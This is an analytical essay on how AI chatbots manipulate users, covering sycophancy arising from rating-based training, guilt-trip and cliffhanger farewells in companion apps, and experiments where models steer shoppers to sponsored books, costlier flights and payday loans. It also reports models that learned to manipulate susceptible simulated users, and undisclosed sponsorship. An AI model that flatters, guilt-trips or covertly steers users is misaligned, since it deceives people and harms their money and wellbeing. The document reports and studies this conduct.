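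Chen and Hiniker count constant follow-up questions as a way of coaxing people to continue. But *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika, found that GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions over four weeks. It also seemed to ask fewer of users with more depression, anxiety or loneliness. The paper treats this as a failing, because a good question can help people work through a problem instead of brooding on it. Follow-up questions are therefore not suspicious in themselves, but one asked just after the user has said goodnight is more concerning than one asked in the middle of a conversation about a difficult week.

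### How training for approval produces flattery

A chatbot can learn to please users without anyone telling it to. Developers commonly show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer, then train a second model to predict these choices and adjust the chatbot to produce answers the second model scores highly. People like hearing they are right, so the chatbot learns to agree with them more than it should. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) found this tendency, known as sycophancy, in five AI assistants. Both human judges and the models trained to predict their choices sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

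OpenAI accidentally gave the best-known demonstration of chatbot sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of the model praising absurd business ideas and applauding someone who had stopped taking medication. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, combined with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

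Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. In Lange's terms, this was a failure of competence rather than loyalty, since OpenAI removed the update once it understood the problem.

Whether this kind of flattery is manipulation depends on the definition. It exploits a weakness, if vanity counts as one, and it is partly hidden, because users can't tell whether the model agrees with them or has learned to agree with everybody. Klenk's definition fits best, since the ratings reward an answer for pleasing the user whether or not it gives them good reasons. Flattery can do more harm than encouraging a bad business plan. Bhat and Long found that Character.AI and Replika sometimes answered prompts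 about violent thoughts in the same warm, supportive tone they used for everything else.

Companies can also train directly for engagement. In 2023, researchers at Chai reported that they had rewarded chatbots for replies likely to keep people talking, which lengthened the average conversation by up to 70 percent in tests on the app's users. Yet in the later audit, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies to goodbyes among the five commercial apps. Its methods may have changed before the audit, but the result suggests that engagement training doesn't always lead to guilt trips.

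Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate those users to get better ratings. Even when only 2 percent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Susceptible people may be harder to identify among real users, but a company that checked only average satisfaction or a few random chats could easily miss this behaviour.

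### Whether an effect survives disclosure

*Perceived AGI* (Cochinescu, 2026) proposes a test for separating acceptable humanlike cues from manipulative ones. A company would give some users the cue and others a version without it, and tell half of each group how the cue works. If the cue has no effect on the users who know how it works, its effect depended on concealment, and the company should abandon the design. Cochinescu runs a companion app and has not yet tried the test on people. He concedes that the test will reject some harmless designs, since explaining a story's tricks can spoil the story.

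The test concerns cues that make a machine seem to have a mind, but it extends easily to goodbyes. If an app told users, "When you leave, this companion sometimes holds something back so that you'll stay," the cliffhanger would probably be much less effective. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of the farewell research for a webinar, reports that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they perceive manipulative intent, but it gives no figures.

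Guilt might well survive, just as attachment to a companion can survive a notice that it is an AI. The guilt trip could therefore pass the test while the cliffhanger fails, though most people would find the guilt trip worse. Defining manipulation as hidden influence has the same problem.

Disclosure can even add to the pressure. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, argues that making a system's workings visible can be manipulative. A companion might write, "They built me to want you to stay. I'm only telling you because I trust you." The first sentence could be fair disclosure, but the second uses it to create a sense of intimacy. So a company has good reason to suspect a cue that fails Cochinescu's test, but it can't assume that every cue that passes is acceptable.

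### The three goodbyes

| | Guilt | Cliffhanger | Good luck tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, the pressure is obvious | Partly, if users don't know that it is a routine tactic | No |
| Bypassing reason | Only on the loose reading | Only on the loose reading | Also on the loose reading |
| Exploiting a weakness | Yes, if concern for others is a weakness | Yes, if curiosity is | Not by itself |
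| Indifference to reasons | Yes, if the company cares only whether it works | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Disclosure test | Probably passes | Probably fails | Probably passes |

Only Klenk's definition covers both the guilt and the cliffhanger without straining the usual meaning of its terms. But it may also count the warm goodbye as manipulation, if a company chose "good luck tomorrow" only because users who received it opened the app more often the next day. That seems too strict when the user wanted encouragement and got it.

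Barnhill's advice gives a better answer. People object to the first two replies because the AI tries to undo a decision the user has announced. In the warm reply, it leaves the decision alone. This suggests a rule for companies that their AI should reply to a goodbye without asking for anything or holding anything back. It can still add a friendly line or a reminder the user asked for. Emergencies are an exception, as with the user who has just written about suicide.

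Fiction is a harder case because an adult might ask for a character who clings, such as a jealous vampire who can't bear to be left. The vampire can plead as much as the story requires, as long as the scene ends when the user plainly says, "I really have to go now."

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU has banned some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025, under two prohibitions in Article 5(1) of the AI Act. To show a violation, a regulator has to prove every element of at least one of them.

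| Element | Point (a) | Point (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distortion | The aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | The aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour |
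| Decision | The person decides something they would not otherwise have decided | No separate requirement |
| Harm | Significant harm to that person, another person or a group, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm to that person or another person, actual or reasonably likely |

The Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative" fits the farewell tactics better than its words about subliminal techniques. De Freitas and colleagues connect the tactics with the latter, but a plea in plain text on the screen isn't subliminal. Although "purposefully" seems to require intent, the Act also covers practices that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour, and under its recitals the provider need not have intended the harm. In guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its data or from human feedback without anyone planning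 it. A company therefore probably can't escape the ban just by showing that its model learned the guilt trip in training.

The experiments would help a regulator prove the decision element, since they show that people stayed when they would otherwise have left. It would be harder to prove that a guilt trip "appreciably" impaired their ability to decide, because three quarters of those who kept chatting also repeated that they were leaving.

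Most cases would fail on the requirement to show significant harm. Staying 82 seconds longer does nobody significant harm. The recitals mention important effects on physical or psychological health or financial interests, and allow for harm that builds up over time. An app might therefore qualify if it kept someone awake past midnight for months until they became ill, but the regulator would have to link the illness to the app's messages rather than to the loneliness that led the person to use it. A suicide threat from an AI companion comes much closer to meeting the requirement, because serious distress is a foreseeable result.

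Point (b) can apply even when a person's ability to make an informed decision isn't impaired, but it protects fewer people. Its list doesn't include loneliness, and the social situations mentioned in the recitals, such as extreme poverty or belonging to a minority, are unlike loneliness. An 80-year-old widower might be covered because of his age, if the app exploits a vulnerability that comes with it.

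A high threshold makes sense for an outright ban, particularly one with fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, but it leaves ordinary emotional pressure to other laws. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive doesn't require significant harm, and the Commission's 2021 guidance on it treats continuing to use a service, such as by scrolling through a feed, as a commercial decision. A consumer authority could therefore cite the 82 extra seconds as evidence that a cliffhanger distorts the average user's behaviour, even though they would be almost no evidence of significant harm under Article 5.

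## Advertising and steering users towards purchases

A company can also use a conversation to sell things. It has four main ways of doing so:

- **An advertisement beside the answer.** A user asks for a mattress under $500. The assistant suggests three, and a labelled box underneath shows a fourth, whose maker paid for the space.
- **A sponsored item placed first.** The assistant describes every mattress neutrally but puts the paying maker's at the top of the list.
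- **A recommendation written to persuade.** The assistant praises the paying maker's mattress and finds small faults with the others.
- **A companion's appeal to buy an upgrade.** An AI companion writes, "I'd love to say goodnight out loud. We'd only need Premium for that." There is no outside advertiser here, because the company is selling its own product.

Steering means shaping a recommendation so that the user picks what benefits the provider or an advertiser. A separate advertisement isn't steering if it doesn't change the AI's answer. A provider can steer users through the order in which products are listed or the reasons given for choosing one. A companion AI can also appeal to its relationship with the user, who may then never compare products.

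### Advisers who also sell

Advisers have a conflict of interest when they could earn more by giving advice that suits the client less well. Their advice may still be good, since a mattress that earns them a commission may also be the best one for the client. But the client can't tell, because a paid recommendation and an honest one can be worded the same way.

People tell an adviser the same things a salesperson would most like to know. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), a post addressed partly to advertisers, points out that ChatGPT users explain "what matters to them, and the constraints they face". If a user shopping for a mattress mentions a $500 budget and worries about sleep, an honest assistant uses the budget to rule out expensive mattresses, but an assistant instructed to sell could use both details to work out which argument might get the user to spend $700.

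### An experiment with sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how well AI can steer people towards purchases. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book, which the readers believed they could keep, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software treated a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, without telling most participants.

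One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups used a chatbot, and each person in them got one of five models at random: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2. The table shows the results per 1,000 shoppers. The detection score is the share of the books each participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no promotion counts as zero.

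| What shoppers used | Chose a sponsored book | Compared with search | Detection score | Fewer kept the book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 224 | – | 2.9% | 12 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 268 | +44 | 3.6% | 32 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 612 | +388 | 17.9% | About 50 |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 555 | +331 | 35.1% | 50 |
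| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 407 | +183 | 9.5% | About 50 |

About 200 in 1,000 shoppers would have picked a sponsored book by chance, so placement had little effect on the search page or in the chat. The difference of 44 per 1,000 between the search and chat groups could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade led 344 more shoppers per 1,000 to pick a sponsored book than placement did in the same chat window. The five models were about equally persuasive.

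When the chatbot tried to persuade shoppers openly, only 223 in 1,000 reported any bias, so at least 389 in 1,000 chose a sponsored book without reporting any. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its aim, 146 in 1,000 reported bias, but it also persuaded far fewer people.

With the "Sponsored" label, there were 57 fewer sponsored choices per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of about 400. Labels may still have an effect, because the figures also fit a real reduction of roughly 120 per 1,000 and the labelled group took part some weeks after the unlabelled one. But even a reduction of 120 would leave labelled persuasion far more effective than neutral placement.

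The chatbots' wording may explain why the label had so little effect. They praised the sponsored books almost every time, described them at much greater length, and often raised doubts about the others. These doubts and the thin descriptions of the alternatives predicted a sponsored choice better than the praise did, though the researchers didn't vary them experimentally. A label shows shoppers which book the chatbot is promoting, but not that the chatbot has also raised doubts about the others.

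No group saw persuasive descriptions on a search page, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect depends on conversation. Some of it probably does, because pitches tailored to what a reader had said were also more likely to succeed, and an ordinary product page can't be tailored that way.

### What random sponsorship leaves unmeasured

The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no better or worse than the others. This makes the experiment fair, but it also means the experiment can't show how much steering harms buyers, because someone who wanted a crime novel and ended up with a different, equally relevant one has lost very little.

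Companies choose whether to advertise, so real advertisers aren't a random fifth of the market. Some may pay for promotion because their products suit the people asking, in which case steering could help those people. Others may pay because their products are overpriced and wouldn't sell otherwise. Salvi and colleagues note that well-matched promotions might persuade even more people, but we can't tell from their results whether buyers would be better or worse off.

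After choosing, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers conclude that the chatbots really convinced people. But most participants took the dollar, even though the books in the catalogue had an average price of $7.40, so they may not have cared much which book they had. They might resist persuasion more if they were spending their own money on a laptop.

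When participants learned which books were sponsored, about 50 fewer per 1,000 kept their book in each persuasion group, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it before. The warning and labels made no difference to this drop, so even people who had already known about the sponsorship seemed to learn something from the full explanation.

### Expensive flights and payday loans

In other experiments, following the chatbot's advice would clearly have cost the user money. *Ads in AI Chatbots* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The instructions encouraged each model to favour airlines that paid the site a commission, but didn't order it to. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at about half the price.

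Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28 percent. On average, the models recommended it to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor. Wu and colleagues worry that people may pretend to be poorer to get honest advice.

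In a second test, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor and asked the assistant to book it. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and Grok 4.1 Fast almost always did. When models mentioned the sponsored flight, they didn't disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models least likely to recommend the expensive flight, didn't disclose it in nearly every such case. The researchers found no false statements about prices, times or stopovers, so a company that checked its chatbot only for false claims would miss all of this.

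The most serious results came from a test in which a user in financial trouble asked for advice. Each model had instructions to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. These lenders make short-term loans at very high cost, yet nine of the ten models tested recommended them at least 60 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did, so a model can follow commercial instructions in general and still refuse a harmful one.

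Telling a model to put customers first doesn't reliably solve the problem. In tests, most models recommended fewer sponsored flights when told to act only in the customer's interest, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended more. These were leading models at the time, and newer ones may behave differently. A company has to test the particular model and instructions it uses.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 47 percent of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53 percent. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on which AI model classified the replies. The same replies from the open-weight models gave a rate of 47, 65 or 71 percent, depending on the classifier.

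They also tried a defence that any user could adopt, a short request added to the user's message for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1 percent for the open-weight models and to zero for the two from OpenAI. The paper's title credits the table, but the request also tells the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, which nearly determines the recommendation. A request with that rule and no table worked almost as well. Someone who also cares about legroom or a short stopover can't reduce the choice to one rule so easily.

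Payday lenders came up in 958 of 1,000 replies from the open-weight models and in all 200 from OpenAI's. The researchers counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even in a warning, and checked only 30 replies by hand, so the true rates may be somewhat lower. Maier and colleagues argue that no prompt would protect these users, because people desperate for money are unable to compare offers. This is plausible, but they tested the prompts only on flights.

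### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI promises not to do what the models in these experiments did. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) sets out five principles. Advertising should support the company's mission by widening access to AI and must not influence ChatGPT's answers. Advertisers don't see conversations, and users can switch off personalisation. OpenAI also promises not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and to put users' trust ahead of revenue.

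The first advertisements in ChatGPT appeared in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. They are labelled and appear below the answer. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said it would match them to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier responses to advertisements. By August, according to Pogorelec's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026), the company said it used only the current topic, rough location and type of device unless the user opted in to more. OpenAI says the details depend on the country and the user's settings.

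ChatGPT uses separate systems to generate answers and select advertisements. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the advertising system turns the conversation into search queries to find matching advertisements, while a language model also suggests candidates. If the advertising system fails, the user still gets an answer. Advertisers then compete in an auction that takes relevance into account, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). They can pay per view or per click.

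This separation is a safeguard because advertisers can't buy more favorable descriptions of their products. Advertising could still shape answers gradually if OpenAI trained its models to give more of the answers that lead to clicks, even without any advertiser asking. The company's principles forbid this, but outsiders would struggle to check whether it complies. They could ask the same questions from free and paid accounts and compare how often advertisers' brands appear, but they would find no difference if OpenAI had changed the model behind both.

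It is also becoming harder to tell advertisements from answers. According to OpenAI's help pages, users can share an advertisement with ChatGPT and ask questions about it. The assistant then discusses a sponsor's product while the user is thinking of buying it. In August OpenAI announced that it would explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users. In advertising, "native" usually means that an advertisement resembles the material around it. The book experiment gives users good reason to prefer advertisements that don't resemble that material.

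### Health, money and minors

At the launch in February, OpenAI kept advertisements away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April it relaxed this rule and stopped blocking advertisements by default near medical, legal and financial advice, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. The original announcement still contained the old promise in August, so someone who had read only that post would wrongly have expected no advertisements next to a question about health insurance. If users rely on an outdated promise like this one, the company risks a complaint of deception.

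OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, now has separate rules for what companies may advertise and where the advertisements may appear. Approved American companies can advertise health insurance, supplements, medical tests, credit cards and personal loans, among other things. Licensed American lawyers can also advertise, though the August version excluded legal services. The policy still forbids advertisements for debt settlement and adult companion apps.

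The placement rules bar advertisements from conversations about a user's own sensitive health condition, grief, loneliness or serious financial hardship. They also bar them from conversations in which the user shows unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Under these rules, the person in the payday loan experiment shouldn't see any advertisements.

A passing mention of a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily rule out advertisements. A widower who asks how to make his late wife's soup may see one for a grocery service, but he should see none when he talks about how much he misses her. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, questions whether a language model can recognise which of the many personal questions people ask are sensitive. This is hardest when a question is both personal and commercial, such as where to buy an inexpensive coffin.

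OpenAI shows no advertisements to users who say they are under 18 or whom its software predicts to be under 18. The protection depends on the accuracy of that prediction, because a 15-year-old whom the software mistakes for an adult will see the same advertisements as adults do.

Independent figures are still limited. In July SE Ranking, a company that sells tools for tracking advertisements, submitted 50,006 commercial questions to ChatGPT in the United States and got an advertisement with 26 percent of them. About 14 percent of the advertisements were no more relevant to the question than to one picked at random. For healthcare questions, the rate of advertisements was 29 percent. Search Engine Journal points out that these were shopping questions and not conversations about personal illness, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI broke its placement rules. To test those rules, a researcher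 would have to write realistic conversations about grief, debt or illness and count the advertisements that appeared.

In March, OpenAI reported that advertisements had no effect on users' trust and that few people dismissed them. These results are reassuring, but they don't show whether the chatbot steers users, because people can be satisfied with a chatbot that is steering them. In the book experiment, participants who used a chatbot were happier than those who used the search page, even when the chatbot served the sponsors' interests. An older study, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), had chatbots work advertisements into their answers. In its test with 179 people, summarised in slides for the FTC, participants rated GPT-4o as more helpful when it served advertisements.

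### What other companies do

| Company | Advertising in and around its AI products |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Labelled advertisements below answers on the Free and Go plans |
| Google | Advertisements in its AI search results |
| Microsoft | Advertisements in Copilot, separate from the answer |
| Meta | Uses conversations with Meta AI to choose advertisements on Facebook and Instagram |
| Anthropic | No advertisements in conversations with Claude |
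| Companion apps | Mainly offers for their own subscriptions and virtual goods |

Quartz reported that Google had also signalled that Gemini, its general assistant, would eventually carry advertising.

Meta's approach is the hardest for users to notice. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise the advertisements and posts they see on its other services, though not at first in the EU or the United Kingdom. Someone who talks to Meta AI about hiking may then see advertisements for boots on Instagram. The answer about hiking can be honest, with no advertisement beside it to label, even though Meta uses the conversation to target advertising elsewhere.

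Anthropic rules out sponsored links beside Claude's answers, advertisers' influence on those answers, and product placements that users didn't ask for. This removes the conflict with outside advertisers, though the company still wants its free users to subscribe. The promise also applies only to Anthropic's own product, so a shop that builds a sales assistant on an Anthropic model can instruct it to promote sponsored products. In the book experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 followed instructions like these and promoted sponsored books about as effectively as the other four models.

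Companion apps have less need for outside advertisers because they can use the user's relationship with the companion to sell their own upgrades. The complaint to the FTC about Replika alleges that the app offered users a paid subscription during emotionally or sexually charged conversations. A "Sponsored" label would add almost nothing, because users can easily tell that an upgrade offer is an offer. The practice is unfair because the offer comes from the companion during such a conversation. A company could avoid most of this unfairness by making its offers in its own name, on a separate screen, and keeping the companion out of the sale.

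### Advertising and free access

The best argument for advertising is that it can pay for free access to AI models. Running them is expensive, and Quartz cited an estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion more than it earned in a year. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and many couldn't afford a subscription. Without advertising, they might get a weaker model, fewer messages or nothing at all.

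So far, though, the advertisements pay for only a small part of this. At the end of August they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, or about one dollar per weekly user, whereas a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. The comparison is unfair because advertising was new and hadn't reached every country, but the gap shows how strongly the company will be tempted to make each advertisement more effective.

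Advertising could also give a company a reason to improve the free version. If better answers make the advertisements next to them more valuable, free users may get a model closer to the one subscribers use. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) explores this possibility but stresses that current plans don't show it happening. Wu and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that people who can't pay will get a much less useful product once a conflict of interest affects its advice.

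OpenAI lets people on the free plan turn off advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day, which gives users who can't pay a limited choice. Keeping access free is a good reason to allow labelled advertisements beside answers. It doesn't justify letting sponsors influence the answers, because free advice is much less useful to people if it works against them.

### Hidden advertising and appeals to children

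American law already covers the most obvious kind of steering. In 2020 the FTC took action against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, because it sold places in rankings that it presented as objective. Wu and colleagues cite the case as a guide to what chatbots must disclose. A booking assistant that recommends a flight because the airline pays commission, without disclosing the commission, does much the same thing.

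The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive blacklists some practices as unfair whatever their effect on the average consumer. These include paid promotion disguised as editorial content, and search results that don't clearly disclose when a company has paid for a higher position. Asking a chatbot for flights to Mumbai looks very much like a search, so the second ban probably applies to undisclosed paid placement in a chatbot's answer, and to undisclosed persuasion if the sponsor's payment also bought a higher position.

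A clearly labelled advertisement would usually fall outside the blacklist, so a regulator would have to rely on the directive's general rules. Those rules let sellers praise what they sell. But suppose the chatbot says, "I've compared all five books and this one suits you best," when its instructions were to favour the sponsored book. Even though the label discloses the payment, the claim misleads the user because no honest comparison took place.

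The directive's blacklist forbids telling consumers that a trader's job or livelihood is in danger unless they buy. A companion that says "They'll delete me if you don't renew" is making a very similar appeal, but it is not a trader and has no livelihood. A regulator would therefore more likely rely on the directive's ban on aggressive practices, which include exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer. If the company wouldn't delete the companion, the message is also deceptive.

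Children have stronger protection. The blacklist bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it for them. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this ban to an online fantasy game that invited players, in informal and youthful language, to buy equipment for their characters. A companion that tells a ten-year-old "Get me the blue dress!" or "Ask your mum for Premium!" would very probably break this rule. "I love the blue dress in the shop" is less direct, so it might be lawful.

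Each chatbot message has only one reader, so a company has a weak defence if it argues, as sellers often do, that it was addressing the general public and not children in particular. If that reader has mentioned being in fifth grade, the company can hardly claim that it was speaking to adults.

The European Commission plans to strengthen these rules with a Digital Fairness Act, which is meant to deal with dark patterns, addictive design, unfair personalisation and commercial pressure on children. The Commission consulted the public from July to October 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so companies have no duties under the act yet and probably won't have any before 2028.

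## Who is vulnerable, and what adults in distress or dependence are owed

Consumer law protects children more strictly than adults partly because age is easy to define. Adults who are grieving, suicidal or attached to a chatbot may need protection just as much, but a sign-up form doesn't identify them. A company's obligations to them depend on what makes a person vulnerable, and lawyers and philosophers disagree about that.

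### Groups, passing states and situations

The law usually defines vulnerable people by group, such as children or people with disabilities. DiPaola and Calo, in *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, object that this leaves out people whose circumstances make them vulnerable. They imagine a man who turns to alcohol after a trauma and then becomes attached to a Replika companion. He is easy to exploit, but he gets no special protection because he doesn't belong to a protected group.

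Rules meant to protect one group can hurt another. Italy's data protection authority complained that Replika didn't protect minors and issued an order against it. Apparently in response, Luka, the company behind the app, removed erotic role-play. This caused many adults such grief that the company posted information about suicide prevention.

De Freitas and Cohen, who argued for disclosure in health apps, instead use the term "contextual vulnerability" for a passing state that depends on circumstances and that the product itself may create. A man who copes well by day may open an app on a bad night and confide far more than he intended because it sounds so understanding. The idea explains why a company can owe something to users with no diagnosis, but it is less helpful for deciding when the state begins and ends, or what the company should do while it lasts.

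Xu and colleagues propose a third idea, the vulnerability situation. It combines the user's condition, the topic of conversation, how the relationship is developing, and product features such as memory and constant availability. Someone can be safe asking a chatbot about tax and at risk an hour later when he asks it whether anyone would miss him.

They developed this idea because they think both usual approaches fail. One is uniform restriction, in which a company refuses sensitive topics or removes warm language for everybody. According to Xu and colleagues, this takes support away from people who benefit from it and drives some of them to less regulated models. They also argue that it targets the wrong source of harm, since "That sounds difficult; here are some options" can foster as much dependence as a warmer reply if the chatbot is always available. This last argument goes too far, because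 warmer models did produce more attachment in a large trial described below.

The other approach is to list vulnerable groups and restrict what their members can do. No list is complete, and people can become vulnerable after a divorce or a diagnosis. Listing a group can also stigmatise its members and give companies an excuse to ignore what those members say they need. Xu and colleagues would still let group membership raise the starting level of protection, above all for children, whose risks may never show in a conversation. But membership shouldn't determine on its own how a chatbot treats someone.

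### A bereaved woman of 78

Xu and colleagues give the example of a 78-year-old, here called Ruth, who lives alone, has congestive heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. In one month of using a chatbot, she could be in all five of the situations they distinguish. The messages and replies in the table are invented.

| Situation | What is at risk | What Ruth writes | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|---|
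| Physical | Her life or health | "My ankles are swollen and I can't breathe lying down" | Tells her at once to get urgent medical help, and how |
| Emotional | Her ability to cope with strong feelings | "It's three in the morning and I can't stop crying" | Acknowledges her grief calmly, without endless reassurance |
| Cognitive | Her judgement of what is true | "The hospital killed him, didn't it?" | Takes her distress seriously, doesn't confirm the theory, and explains how to ask for his records |
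| Autonomy | Her control over her own decisions | "My son wants me to sell the house. Just tell me what to do" | Sets out the options and asks what matters to her |
| Relational | Her ties to other people | "You're the only one I talk to now" | Stays friendly, claims no special bond, and asks whom she might like to ring |

A company that protects users according to a list of vulnerable groups would handle Ruth badly. She is old, chronically ill and isolated, and the rules for these groups may conflict. If the company applies the strictest rule, she may lose a conversation that comforts her. If it applies whichever rule matches first, her protection is arbitrary. A 58-year-old woman with the same illness and grief might get no protection.

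Contextual vulnerability fits her grief better, and it draws attention to how an app that answers at three in the morning may deepen her need for it. But a company needs the situations to tell that her message about breathing calls for interruption and her message about the house doesn't. The situations also allow for the comfort she gets. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a case study in which a chatbot helped one mourner express grief. Another mourner's chat turned into a simulated conversation with the person who had died, which brought comfort and acceptance. Two cases are too few to show how often this goes well, but they are a reason not to forbid such chats to everyone who is old or bereaved.

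The main objection to the situation approach is that it needs a lot of surveillance, as Lange's duty to monitor for slow harm does, because the system has to compare Ruth's conversations over weeks. Xu and colleagues want each assessment to expire so it doesn't become a permanent label. The company could delete its conclusions, but it would have to keep the chats to reach them again. Xu and colleagues also want the system to infer no more than the reply requires and to let users dispute its assessment, which would reduce the intrusion but not remove it.

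It would also be hard to enforce. An inspector can check within minutes whether an app displays a crisis line, but not whether its replies suited Ruth's circumstances over a month. Xu and colleagues suggest testing models with long conversations, for example to see whether a model starts claiming an exclusive bond. They concede that current systems cannot reliably recognise situations and adjust to them. The approach is therefore better suited to training and testing models than to defining offences. Legislators still need simpler rules, even though those will miss people like the man who drinks.

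### What studies of adults have found

There is fairly good evidence that companion chatbots help in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. In a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 30 of 1,006 students who used Replika reported that it had eased their suicidal thoughts. That is a serious benefit, though the survey had no comparison group and relied on the students' own accounts.

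A chatbot designed for treatment can reduce symptoms of depression. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly gave about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders access to Therabot and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by an average of 51 percent among depressed users, far more than among depressed people on the waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations for danger, a safeguard that ordinary companion apps don't offer.

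Studies of longer use by the general public are less encouraging. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint project of MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. But the study had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

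People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers didn't assign the extra time, and loneliness may have led people to talk longer, so this finding doesn't establish that longer use caused the harm. The researchers did assign voice or text and the type of topic, with mixed results. With time held constant, both voices were associated with less loneliness and dependence than text, but this advantage disappeared with heavy use. Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence.

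*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million real conversations. A small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of that content, while most people's use was neutral or practical. An average over all users would therefore hide most of what a company needs to know about dependence.

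The best evidence that design itself causes attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers found a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. They added or subtracted this direction to make five versions of one model, from cold and formal to very warm. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

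At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, the warmer versions also left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew. People wanted the AI more while enjoying it less, a pattern researchers also see in addiction. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. Warmth didn't make the model seem more helpful either, which weakens a company's defence that users need the warmth.

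Attachment peaked with moderately warm versions, because very warm ones put people off. The median model released in 2025 was already on the warm side of the scale, so a company can't assume its product is safe just because it is less effusive than Replika.

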